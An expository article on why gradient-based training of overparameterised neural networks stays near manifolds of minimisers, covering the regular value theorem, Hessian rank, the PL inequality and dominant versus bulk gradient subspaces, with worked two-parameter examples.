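# Why training stays near manifolds of minimisers in overparameterised networks, and how this is proved

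## What does it mean for training to stay near a manifold of minimisers?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to make the function fit a set of examples. Large networks usually have far more parameters than the examples can determine, so many different settings fit the data equally well. These settings usually form a smooth surface in the space of all settings. Such a surface, in any number of dimensions, is called a manifold. A curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and the skin of a ball is a two-dimensional one. Training that has come close to such a surface tends to remain close to it, though "remain close" can mean several things.

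### The basic terms

The parameter vector θ is the list of all D parameters, pictured as one point in a space of D dimensions. Suppose there are n training examples, each with an input aᵢ and a target bᵢ, and let f(θ, aᵢ) be the network's output on the i-th input. The training loss measures the misfit. For problems with numerical targets the usual choice is the squared error:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ½‖f(θ, aᵢ) − bᵢ‖²

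This loss is zero exactly when the network's output matches every target, in which case we say θ interpolates the data. If each target consists of q numbers, interpolating the data means solving N = nq equations in D unknowns, and a network with D > N is overparameterised. The manifold of minimisers, Γ, is a smooth surface on which every point is a local minimum of L. For an overparameterised network with squared error, Γ normally consists of the values of θ that interpolate the data and has dimension D − N.

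The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps the other way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

Here η is the learning rate, and the points θₖ are called iterates. Gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), is the continuous-time version of gradient descent. Gradient descent approaches it as η shrinks, with 1/η steps covering about one unit of flow time. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random subset of the examples, called a mini-batch. The error in that estimate is called gradient noise.

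The Hessian is the D × D matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures the loss's curvature. Its eigenvectors are the directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. The loss curves steeply along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and is level, to second order, along those with eigenvalue zero.

At a point of Γ, tangent directions run along the surface and normal directions are perpendicular to it. MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, show that for squared error the Hessian distinguishes the two, provided the N equations are independent at that point. The tangent directions are exactly those with eigenvalue zero, and the remaining eigenvectors span the normal directions. This is because, when every error is zero, the Hessian is JᵀJ up to a constant, where J is the matrix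 of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A direction therefore has zero curvature exactly when a small move along it leaves all the outputs unchanged to first order.

Sharpness here is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, as in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) instead uses the word for the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. A "flat" minimiser can therefore mean one with a small largest eigenvalue or one with a small trace, and in a large network these need not be the same point.

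### A running example

Two parameters are enough to show most of this. Take

L(x, y) = ½(1 − xy)²

This is the loss of a two-layer network that multiplies its input by x and then by y, trained on the single input 1 with target 1, so D = 2 and N = 1. The minimisers are the points with xy = 1, which form a hyperbola with one branch where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative.

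The Hessian has y² and x² on its diagonal and 2xy − 1 in both off-diagonal entries. On the curve, 2xy − 1 equals 1, so the determinant is x²y² − 1 = 0 and the trace is x² + y². The eigenvalues are therefore 0 and x² + y². The eigenvector for 0 is (x, −y), which is tangent to the curve, and the eigenvector for x² + y² is (y, x), which is perpendicular to it. Because only one eigenvalue is nonzero, the sharpness equals the trace here. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves the same for any loss that depends only on the product xy.

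On the curve, the sharpness x² + y² equals (x − y)² + 2, so its minimum is 2, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). It has no maximum, since x can grow without limit while y shrinks.

| Point on the curve | Hessian, row by row | Eigenvalue along the curve | Sharpness (eigenvalue across it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0.5) | (0.25, 1), (1, 4) | 0 | 4.25 |
| (2.5, 0.4) | (0.16, 1), (1, 6.25) | 0 | 6.41 |

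All three points have zero loss and give the same network function, but they differ in how steeply the loss rises away from the curve. Moving 0.1 perpendicular to the curve raises the loss by about 0.01 at (1, 1) and about 0.03 at (2.5, 0.4).

Gradient descent started at (2, 0.6) with η = 0.1 shows the ordinary behaviour. The product xy falls from 1.2 to 1.113, 1.065 and 1.038 over the first three steps, and the iterates settle at about (1.97, 0.51), within 0.003 of the point on the curve nearest to the start.

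### Four claims that are often run together

"Training stays near Γ" can stand for any of these:

1. The iterates reach Γ, or come within a small distance of it, from a start that may be far away.
2. The iterates stay within a small distance of Γ, for ever or for a stated number of steps.
3. The iterates converge to one point of Γ.
4. The iterates move along Γ.

Gradient descent can fail to reach a minimiser even in the example. From any start on the line y = −x, it remains on that line, and with small steps it converges to the origin, where the gradient is zero and the loss is ½. Such starts are rare in the plane, but for networks in general, gradient descent on the plain training loss is not guaranteed to reach a minimiser either, as Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) point out. Their paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, proves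 that with weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of θ, the iterates enter a neighbourhood of the global minimisers. This is weaker than proving that they converge to a point in that neighbourhood. The conditions for the result include a layer with more than N parameters and a cap on the learning rate.

Training can start very close to Γ and still move away from it. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) plots a run on the hyperbola with η = ½ that starts at (2.5, 0.41), about 0.01 from the curve. In the first three steps, |1 − xy| grows from 0.025 to 0.055, 0.121 and 0.267, because the sharpness there exceeds 2/η = 4. The iterates leave that stretch of the curve and later converge to a flatter point on it, so the run converges to Γ without staying near it throughout.

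Near Γ, gradient descent without noise converges to the surface and stops, while noisy gradient descent may continue to travel along it (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024, *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*). Not every kind of noise has this effect. At an interpolating point each example's own gradient is zero, so mini-batch SGD does not move. In their small-step limit, Shalova and colleagues find no movement along Γ from mini-batch noise on either of the two timescales they study, but they do find it for label noise, which perturbs the training targets afresh at every step. Under label noise with a constant learning rate, the iterates never settle and keep fluctuating around Γ at a distance of order √η, so claims 2 and 4 can hold while claim 3 is false.

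### Fast across, slow along

The example also shows why the motion has two speeds. We add label noise by replacing the target 1 with 1 + ε, where ε is a new random number at each step. The current error is then r = 1 + ε − xy, and one step turns x into x + ηry and y into y + ηrx.

The gap 1 − xy, which measures displacement across the curve, shrinks at each step by a factor of about 1 − η(x² + y²), apart from the new noise. We can measure position along the curve by x² − y², which is 3.75 at (2, 0.5) and 0 at (1, 1). Each step multiplies this quantity by exactly 1 − η²r², an identity that Gan uses in the case without noise. Each step's return towards the curve is therefore of order η, while its movement along the curve is of order η².

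With η = 0.01 and ε = ±0.1, the gap near (2, 0.5) falls to about a third in 23 steps, while the coordinate x² − y² takes about a million steps to shrink by the same factor. Halving η doubles the first step count and quadruples the second. Without label noise, r goes to zero and the multipliers approach 1 too fast for their effect to accumulate, so the movement along the curve dies out, as claim 3 states.

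The same two scales appear in general theorems. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) shows that the optimiser gets near Γ in about 1/η steps, up to a logarithmic factor, and then moves along it for about 1/η² steps. The analysis covers both SGD and Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately.

The separation is possible because the gradient is almost perpendicular to the zero-loss set near its well-behaved parts. Musat (2025) proves this in *The Geometry of Grokking*, showing that the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any tangent direction is at most a constant times the distance to the set. The loss therefore pushes the iterates back towards Γ but hardly moves them along it, so any other steady influence, even a weak one, can determine most of their movement along Γ.

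Weight decay can also move training along Γ, even without noise. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) studies gradient flow with a small weight decay λ. As λ shrinks, the path first follows the ordinary flow down to Γ, then drifts along Γ towards shorter parameter vectors after a time of order 1/λ. Musat illustrates this with a two-weight linear model that learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Its weights start at (−1, 1), move quickly to about (0, 2), and then move slowly along the line of perfect fits to about (1, 1). The curvature is the same everywhere on that line, so training can move along Γ without moving towards flatter points.

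### What "once started nearby" assumes

Most of the precise theorems assume that training starts close to Γ. Li, Wang and Arora assume that gradient flow started anywhere in some neighbourhood of Γ ends on Γ, and that the Hessian has constant rank on Γ. In the hyperbola example, such a neighbourhood has to leave out the line y = −x. The main theorem on Adam similarly requires the first iterate to lie within some fixed small distance of Γ. The run from (2.5, 0.41) showed that the learning rate must also suit the part of Γ near the start.

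Fehrman, Gess and Jentzen (2019), in *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions*, start SGD at a random point in a bounded region that overlaps Γ. Their bound on the failure probability contains a constant below 1 that includes the chance of starting outside the basin of attraction. Running SGD enough times independently and keeping the best run makes that part of the failure probability as small as desired. They also have to bound the chance that SGD leaves the basin after entering it, since noisy steps can eventually carry a run out of a bounded neighbourhood.

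None of this explains how training gets near Γ from a random initialisation. One popular idea is that with enough parameters, Γ passes close to almost every starting point. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) calls this "essentially conjectural" and notes that counterexamples are easy to construct. A local convergence result in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) also depends on starting near the solution manifold. The paper says this condition "appears hard to guarantee" and gives a heuristic argument that it holds when D is much larger than N.

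The intuition is easiest to see if Γ is a flat subspace through the origin. With D parameters and N constraints, a random start drawn from a standard Gaussian has length about √D but lies only about √N from the subspace, because only N directions are perpendicular to it. With a million parameters and ten thousand constraints, the length is about 1,000 and the distance about 100. The distance is small relative to the length, but it may still be much larger than the small fixed distance that the local theorems require, and the estimate may not hold for a curved Γ.

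In *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) prove that Γ is near the starting point rather than assuming it. Under conditions on the loss in a neighbourhood of that point, they show that gradient descent converges at a geometric rate, by a nearly direct route, to a global minimiser almost as close to the start as any. This covers claims 1 and 3. Showing that a particular network meets those conditions at its random initialisation requires a separate proof.

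## Why do the minimisers form a manifold, and what is its dimension?

The hyperbola xy = 1 is a curve because one equation in two unknowns leaves one degree of freedom. The regular value theorem extends this count to N equations in D unknowns and gives a condition under which Γ has dimension D − N.

### From equations to a surface

The network's outputs on all the training examples form a vector F(θ) of length N, and the targets form a vector b. The parameters that interpolate the data are the solutions of F(θ) = b. The Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of F, has one row for each of the N outputs and one column for each of the D parameters. We call b a regular value of F if J has rank N at every solution, meaning that its rows are linearly independent. If b is a regular value and solutions exist, then by the regular value theorem they form a smooth manifold of dimension D − N.

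The proof uses the implicit function theorem. At a solution θ*, the matrix J has N linearly independent columns. We write u for the N matching parameters and v for the remaining D − N. The square block of derivatives with respect to u is invertible, so the theorem gives a smooth function g such that, near θ*, F(u, v) = b exactly when u = g(v). The parameters in v can therefore vary freely near θ*. Since the same argument applies at every solution, the solution set is a smooth manifold of dimension D − N.

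The tangent space to the surface is the kernel of J, the set of directions that J sends to zero. Along any curve θ(t) in the surface, F stays equal to b, so differentiating gives Jθ′ = 0. Every tangent direction therefore lies in the kernel. The tangent space and the kernel both have dimension D − N, so they are equal.

For the hyperbola, F = xy and J = (y, x), which is zero only at the origin, where F = 0. Every target except 0 is therefore a regular value. If the target is 1, we can solve for x and get x = 1/y. The solutions for target 0 are the two coordinate axes, and near the origin, where they cross, neither coordinate determines the other.

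### Cooper's theorem

Nobody can check the rank of J at every solution of a real network. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, avoided this check by using Sard's theorem, which implies that the set of target vectors that are not regular values has measure zero. A target vector drawn from any continuous probability density is therefore a regular value with probability one.

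Cooper's theorem applies to squared-error loss with distinct inputs, for any architecture with D > N whose outputs depend smoothly on the parameters. A smooth activation function (the nonlinear function inside each neuron) normally ensures this smooth dependence. Under these conditions, the zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension D − N, after an arbitrarily small change to the targets if one is needed. In the two-parameter example, changing the target from 0 to 0.001 turns the cross into a hyperbola. The journal version is *Global Minima of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021).

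Whether the surface is non-empty depends on the architecture. Cooper proves that it is for feedforward networks with one output whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The activation must be smooth, zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. Cooper projects the training inputs onto a line on which they remain distinct and numbers them in order. The j-th neuron gets a threshold between inputs j − 1 and j, so it is active only from input j onwards. The table of activations is then a triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. Such a matrix is invertible, so for any targets, some choice of output weights reproduces them. This existence proof does not cover ReLU, max(0, z), which is not smooth, or tanh, which is not zero for negative inputs, although the dimension count does cover tanh networks.

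The "either empty" case can occur in a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Such a network computes a linear function of its input however many layers it has. With k input coordinates and one output, it can fit more than k examples in general position only if the targets come from a linear function. Almost any small change to such targets leaves no solution.

When the targets come from a non-zero linear function with k coefficients, the solutions form a smooth manifold of dimension D − k, even with infinitely many examples. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* by applying the regular value theorem to the coefficients instead of the outputs. So N is only an upper bound on the number of independent constraints.

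Other work seeks full rank at almost every parameter vector rather than for almost every target. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves that for a class of analytic networks, J has rank N outside a set of parameters of measure zero. Any stationary point outside that set is a global minimum, because the gradient is, up to a constant, Jᵀ times the vector of errors, and when Jᵀ has rank N this product is zero only if every error is zero. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025) shows that J almost always has full rank if the matrix of training inputs does, and notes that rank loss may be more common otherwise.

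Neither result proves that Γ is smooth. Γ has measure zero in parameter space, so a measure-zero set of exceptions could contain part or all of it. Sard's theorem avoids this difficulty because its exceptions are targets rather than parameters.

### The Hessian on Γ

Differentiating the squared error twice gives

∇²L = (1/n)(JᵀJ + Σⱼ rⱼ∇²Fⱼ)

where rⱼ is the error in the j-th output. On Γ the second term vanishes, which leaves the multiple of JᵀJ met earlier. Since wᵀJᵀJw = ‖Jw‖² for any direction w, the Hessian there has the same kernel and the same rank as J, so its rank is at most N. A symmetric D × D matrix of rank s has D − s zero eigenvalues, so "the Hessian has low rank" and "the loss has many flat directions" are the same fact.

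For a network with a million parameters and a thousand training examples, each with ten outputs, N = 10,000. If the equations are independent, the Hessian on Γ has 10,000 positive eigenvalues and 990,000 zero ones. With 50,000 examples, half of the eigenvalues would be positive. With 100,000 examples, N would equal D, and independent equations would have only isolated solutions.

*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) studies the two terms of the Hessian separately and derives the exact rank of the first for deep linear networks. If the inputs span 64 dimensions, there are ten outputs and every hidden layer has at least ten neurons, the rank is 640 regardless of the number of examples. With ten thousand examples, N would be 100,000, which overstates the number of normal directions more than a hundredfold.

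They also trained a linear network with hidden layers of 25, 20 and 15 neurons on targets from another linear network. As the errors shrank, the rank of the full Hessian fell to that of the first term. Before the errors reach zero, the second term can make the zero eigenvalues slightly positive or negative. This fits the measured spectra of trained networks, in which most eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are slightly negative.

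However, a low-rank Hessian is not evidence that training has reached Γ. Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, identifies families of critical points at which the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and D − 1 zeros. They exist in fully connected networks of depth four or more with a smooth activation that is zero at zero. At these points the network's output is the same for every input, so it fits the data only if all the targets are equal.

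### Which dimension is small?

In the example with a million parameters, Γ has dimension 990,000 and codimension 10,000, where the codimension is the number of normal directions. Writers sometimes call Γ low-dimensional. This mistake is easy to make because Γ has zero volume in parameter space, as any surface does, and only the normal directions change the loss to second order.

The term "intrinsic dimension" can cause the same confusion. Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for an experiment that restricts training to a random flat subspace of parameter space and finds the smallest subspace dimension at which training still succeeds. Araya and colleagues formalise this by defining the intrinsic dimension of a solution set as the smallest d such that a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. If the solution set is flat, this is exactly its codimension, so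 a small intrinsic dimension means a large set of solutions.

The intrinsic dimension of a curved manifold can be larger than its codimension, which is the number of normal directions. In three-dimensional space, a plane and the surface of a ball both have codimension 1. A random line meets the plane with probability one, so the plane's intrinsic dimension is also 1. But a random line or plane can miss the ball entirely, so the intrinsic dimension of its surface is 3. For any smooth manifold, the codimension is a lower bound on the intrinsic dimension, and the gap between them depends on the manifold's global shape. The random-subspace experiments therefore give only an upper bound on the codimension, even if training in the subspace always finds a solution when one exists.

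### Symmetry as a second source of flat directions

Some changes to the parameters leave the network's output unchanged on every input, not just on the training data. In a ReLU network, for example, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any γ > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by γ. This gives one flat direction per neuron. In the two-parameter example, the same rescaling, (x, y) → (γx, y/γ), moves a point along its branch of the hyperbola.

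If two neurons have the same incoming weights, the network's output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so we can also shift weight from one to the other without changing it. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value.

These directions are among the D − N already counted, because they leave the training outputs unchanged and so lie in the kernel of J. They matter because they exist for any amount of data, even when N exceeds D. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, Singh and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on the data, that the Hessian at a zero-loss minimum has at least one zero eigenvalue for each active neuron, which is as many as rescaling alone produces.

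The effect can be large. Suppose a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons learns, from infinitely many examples, a function that five such neurons can compute. The network has 102,000 parameters. In one family of solutions, five neurons compute the function and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero, with arbitrary incoming weights and biases. That family alone has dimension 100,495. Araya and colleagues prove bounds that put the intrinsic dimension in this setting between 1,490 and 1,505, although the number of equations is infinite.

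Symmetry also helps to connect the solutions. Reordering the neurons of a layer leaves the function unchanged, so a network with one hidden layer that needs all three of its neurons to fit the data has at least 3! = 6 equivalent solutions. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves that, if the activation is smooth and these six are the only solutions and are isolated, adding a fourth neuron joins them into one connected set of 60 flat pieces. A path between two solutions starts with a spare neuron whose outgoing weights are zero. Its incoming weights change until they match those of a working neuron, whose outgoing weights are then transferred to it, leaving the original neuron spare.

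Şimşek and colleagues call this connected set a manifold, but it is not smooth where two flat pieces cross. With finitely many examples, such pieces can lie inside a larger smooth surface.

An extra neuron also connects the two branches of the hyperbola. With two hidden neurons the condition becomes x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = 1, whose solutions form a smooth, connected, three-dimensional surface. To get from x₁ = y₁ = 1 to x₁ = y₁ = −1, we lower y₁ to 0 while raising x₂y₂ from 0 to 1, move x₁ from 1 to −1, and then lower y₁ to −1 while returning x₂y₂ to 0.

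Two training runs of a larger network from different starting points usually end at different parameters, but Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues both found in 2018 that they could often build a path between the two endpoints along which the loss rises very little. This finding, called mode connectivity, is expected if Γ is large and connected, but it is only indirect evidence that Γ is a manifold. The path may leave Γ, since the loss can rise slightly along it, and a single path gives no information about the dimension or smoothness of the set around it. Cooper's theorem does not imply that Γ is connected either.

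### Where the manifold assumption fails

The solution set can have singular points, where it is not a manifold. In the two-parameter example with target 0, the loss is ½(xy)² and the solution set is the two axes. They cross at the origin, so the set does not look like a curve there. The Hessian at (t, 0) or (0, t) has eigenvalues 0 and t², so its rank is 1 everywhere on the axes except at the origin, where it drops to 0. By Cooper's theorem, such points occur only for exceptional targets, but targets in practice are often special values, such as exact zeros and ones.

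**Activations with corners.** ReLU divides parameter space into regions. Within each region, the same neurons are active on the same examples, so F is a polynomial and the usual count applies. But pieces of Γ from neighbouring regions can meet at a corner, and they can have different dimensions. For example, if a neuron is inactive on every training example, small changes to any of its weights leave the training loss unchanged.

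Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once every example is classified correctly, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a factor greater than one lowers the loss. As this factor grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so it has no finite minimiser and Γ is empty.

Weight decay restores a finite minimiser but also removes flat directions. Adding ½λ(x² + y²) to the loss ½(1 − xy)², with λ between 0 and 1, shrinks the hyperbola of minimisers to the two points x = y = ±√(1 − λ). At these points, the Hessian eigenvalue along the old curve rises from 0 to 2λ. With λ = 0.01, the two eigenvalues are 0.02 and 1.98, so the loss still curves only weakly in that direction.

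Weight decay preserves some symmetries. If the hidden layer has m linear neurons, x and y become vectors with m entries and Γ has dimension 2m − 1. With weight decay, the minimisers satisfy x = y and ‖x‖² = 1 − λ, so they form a sphere of dimension m − 1. Rotating x and y together changes neither the fit nor the penalty, whereas rescaling them changes the penalty.

### Constant rank and the PL inequality

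Convergence proofs often do not mention manifolds at all. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which bounds the excess loss by the squared gradient norm:

L(θ) − L_min ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2μ)

for some μ > 0 and all θ near a minimiser. It rules out regions where the loss is still well above its minimum but the gradient is almost zero.

In the two-parameter example, the ratio ‖∇L‖²/(2L) equals x² + y², whatever the target. Near the hyperbola xy = 1, the ratio is close to 2 or larger, so the inequality holds there with any μ below 2. With target 0, the ratio shrinks to zero at the crossing, so no positive μ works near the crossing.

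Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, prove that for a twice continuously differentiable loss, the PL inequality holds near a minimiser if and only if the minimisers there form a smooth surface Γ and the kernel of the Hessian is the tangent space of Γ. The condition on the kernel is called the Morse–Bott property, and it means that the loss curves upwards in every direction normal to Γ.

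One direction of the proof uses a Taylor expansion. At a small distance δ from the surface, the excess loss is of order δ² and the gradient is of order δ, so the squared gradient is at least a constant multiple of the excess loss.

The other direction is more surprising, because the PL inequality does not involve a surface. Rebjock and Boumal first show that every non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimiser must be at least μ. Eigenvalues vary continuously along the set of minimisers, so none can cross the gap between zero and μ. The rank s of the Hessian is therefore constant among nearby minimisers.

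The proof next considers the points near one minimiser where the gradient has no component along any of the s eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues at that minimiser. This gives s independent equations, so the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension D − s. Every nearby minimiser lies on this surface because its gradient is zero. Conversely, the PL inequality forces the gradient near Γ to lie almost entirely along those s eigenvectors, so if these components vanish, the whole gradient does, and the point is a minimiser. The surface and the set of minimisers are therefore the same near the chosen minimiser.

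For the converse, the Hessian's rank must be constant and must also equal the number of normal directions. Li, Wang and Arora include this second condition in their constant-rank assumption. For example, the minimisers of L(x, y) = y⁴ form the line y = 0, where the Hessian has constant rank zero, but the PL inequality fails because the loss is too flat across the line. For squared error with an exact fit, it is enough that J has constant rank throughout a neighbourhood of Γ.

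The loss must also have continuous second derivatives. The function x²y²/(x² + y²), set to zero at the origin, has continuous first derivatives but not continuous second derivatives. It satisfies the PL inequality, yet its minimisers form a cross, which is not a manifold.

The constant μ in the PL inequality can be no larger than the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Hessian on Γ. In tanh networks, Singh and colleagues found many eigenvalues that were tiny but not exactly zero. If the same is true on Γ, μ may be so small that the convergence the inequality guarantees is too slow to be useful.

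## Does training move in only a few directions?

On Γ the Hessian can have as many as N positive eigenvalues. In trained classifiers only a few are large, often about one per class, and the gradient usually lies almost entirely in the corresponding steep directions. Training still depends on the other directions, since it stalls when researchers confine it to the steep ones.

### About one large eigenvalue per class

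Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian for small networks. In one with about 5,000 parameters, most eigenvalues were close to zero at the end of training. They called these eigenvalues the bulk, and called the few larger ones that were separate from the bulk outliers.

To see what determines the number of outliers, they trained a ReLU network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 neurons on data drawn from k Gaussian clusters, one per class. They found exactly k large eigenvalues for k = 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. In their experiments, some small negative eigenvalues remained after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, so training had not ended exactly at a minimum.

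Papyan found the same pattern in 2018 in networks with tens of millions of parameters. The outliers came from the part of the Hessian that contains only first derivatives of the outputs, which for squared error is the JᵀJ term. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) explains why the number of outliers matches the number of classes. For cross-entropy, this part of the Hessian is an average of matrices vvᵀ, where each v is a weighted derivative of one output on one example. With C classes and C outputs, the vectors fall into C² groups. After some training, groups from the same true class lie close together, except for some nearly zero vectors, and form C tight clusters. If every vector equalled the centre of its cluster, the matrix would have rank at most C. The scatter around the centres adds many smaller eigenvalues.

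This clustering takes time to develop. When a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, was trained on the ImageNet photographs, the groups clustered by output at first and did not cluster by true class until about the 18th pass through the data.

The number of outlier eigenvalues often, but not always, matches the number of classes, according to *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020). The outliers can be much larger than the bulk eigenvalues. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight clear outliers in a trained ResNet-50, ranging from 20.5 to 828.6, while the median bulk eigenvalue was 0.0134. These figures come from a single numerical estimate on 128 examples.

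### Gradients point in the steep directions

The dominant subspace is the span of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where k is usually the number of classes. The bulk subspace contains every direction perpendicular to it. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in the dominant subspace. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Both datasets have ten classes. In all three networks, this share started small and quickly rose to nearly 1.

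For a wider range of runs, they used a measure that needs less computation, the cosine between the gradient g and Hg, where H is the Hessian. They estimated that this cosine would be about 0.87 for a random vector in the dominant subspace and close to zero for one in the whole parameter space. Averaged over the last 1,000 steps, it was 0.96 for a fully connected network on MNIST, 0.89 for a convolutional network trained with Adam, and 0.86 for networks trained on random labels. The cosine is only indirect evidence that the gradient lies in the dominant subspace, because a gradient along a single bulk eigenvector can also give a cosine of 1.

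The dominant subspace also changed little after about the first 100 steps, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao also found in 2019 that gradients mostly align with the outlier eigenvectors, as Deng, Liao and colleagues note in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026).

Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred from these two observations that learning may happen mostly in the dominant subspace. To first order, a gradient step changes the loss by −η‖g‖². If almost all of ‖g‖² comes from the dominant part of g, a step that uses only that part should lower the loss almost as much. They noted that this argument assumes the first-order approximation is accurate.

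### Training with only part of each update

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the inference directly on three small networks trained with squared error and mini-batches of 50.

| Network | Training data | Classes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MLP), 3 layers, width 200 | 5,000 MNIST images | 10 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional (CNN), 3 layers, width 32 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 0.001 |
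| Transformer, 2 layers, width 64, 8 attention heads | 1,000 sentences from SST2, labelled by sentiment | 2 | 0.001 |

They defined alignment as the length of the gradient's dominant part divided by the length of the whole gradient. Each network trained with ordinary SGD until a running average of the alignment passed 0.95, at which point about 90% of the squared length is dominant. From there they compared three ways of continuing:

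- SGD applied the full update.
- Dom-SGD projected each update onto the dominant subspace.
- Bulk-SGD projected each update onto the bulk subspace.

They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step, so an outdated subspace cannot explain the results.

In all three networks, the loss stopped falling under Dom-SGD and rose slowly in the long run. Under Bulk-SGD it fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD, although Bulk-SGD discarded most of each update. The parameters stayed close to the switching point under Dom-SGD, but kept moving away from it at similar speeds under the other two methods. Dom-SGD also stalled with cross-entropy loss and in two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet8.

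The switch came when training accuracy was only about 53% for the CNN and 69% for the transformer. Both networks were still far from fitting their data, so the result is not specific to the neighbourhood of Γ.

Replacing full updates with bulk updates can make training unstable. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) describes training an MLP and a CNN on CIFAR-10 with Bulk-SGD from the first step. Stable runs often matched or beat SGD's accuracy, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged early. One likely reason is that bulk updates cannot correct a displacement in the steep directions.

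### Why a large gradient can make no progress

Song and colleagues explain the result with a valley in two parameters:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The valley's walls are steep in the x direction and its floor slopes gently in the y direction. With η = 0.0001, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999. After 100 steps from (1, 1), x is about 0.00003 and y is still 0.99. The gradient is (1000x, y), so by then it points almost entirely along the floor.

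To imitate mini-batches, they randomly add either 100xy or −100xy to the loss at each step. This noise keeps pushing x away from zero, typically to a distance of about y/44. That distance is small, but the steep curvature multiplies it by 1,000 in the gradient. At (0.01, 0.5), for example, the gradient is (10, 0.5) and the alignment is 0.999. Yet x contributes only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175. The rest comes from y, which Dom-SGD never changes.

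A short calculation shows why the steps in x make no lasting progress. Take one direction with curvature h, displacement c and gradient noise of variance κ². One step along it changes the loss on average by

−ηh²c² + ½η²h(h²c² + κ²)

The negative term is the first-order decrease that Gur-Ari and colleagues had in mind. The positive term is the second-order increase from taking a finite, noisy step. Without noise, c shrinks to zero, but with noise the average of c² settles at ηκ²/(2h − ηh²), where the two terms cancel exactly. The iterates then move back and forth across the valley. The gradient at each step still points mostly across it, but moving in that direction no longer lowers the loss on average.

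Deng and colleagues analyse the same effect for high-dimensional quadratic losses. They prove that if the dominant eigenvalues are far enough above the bulk, then for some range of learning rates, dominant steps raise the expected loss and bulk steps lower it. The result applies while the loss is well above its final level. Their proof lets the dominant subspace grow in proportion to D, whereas in the measured networks it has about as many dimensions as there are classes.

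They also calculate how strong the alignment eventually becomes. If the noise is equally strong in all directions and η is small, the share of the squared gradient in the dominant directions approaches those directions' share of the Hessian's trace. Suppose ten eigenvalues equal 100 and 100,000 equal 0.001. The ten large eigenvalues then make up 1,000/1,100, or about 91%, of the trace. With a million small eigenvalues, they would make up only half. Strong alignment therefore requires the steep directions to have more total curvature than all the others combined, not just larger individual eigenvalues.

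Song and colleagues confirmed the role of noise in the MLP. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000, the alignment fell almost at once from near 1 to near 0. Switching from gradient descent to SGD restored it just as quickly. The loss changed smoothly through both switches, and separate runs of SGD and gradient descent from the same start followed nearly the same path. The gradient's direction at a single point is therefore a poor guide to the direction of training over many steps.

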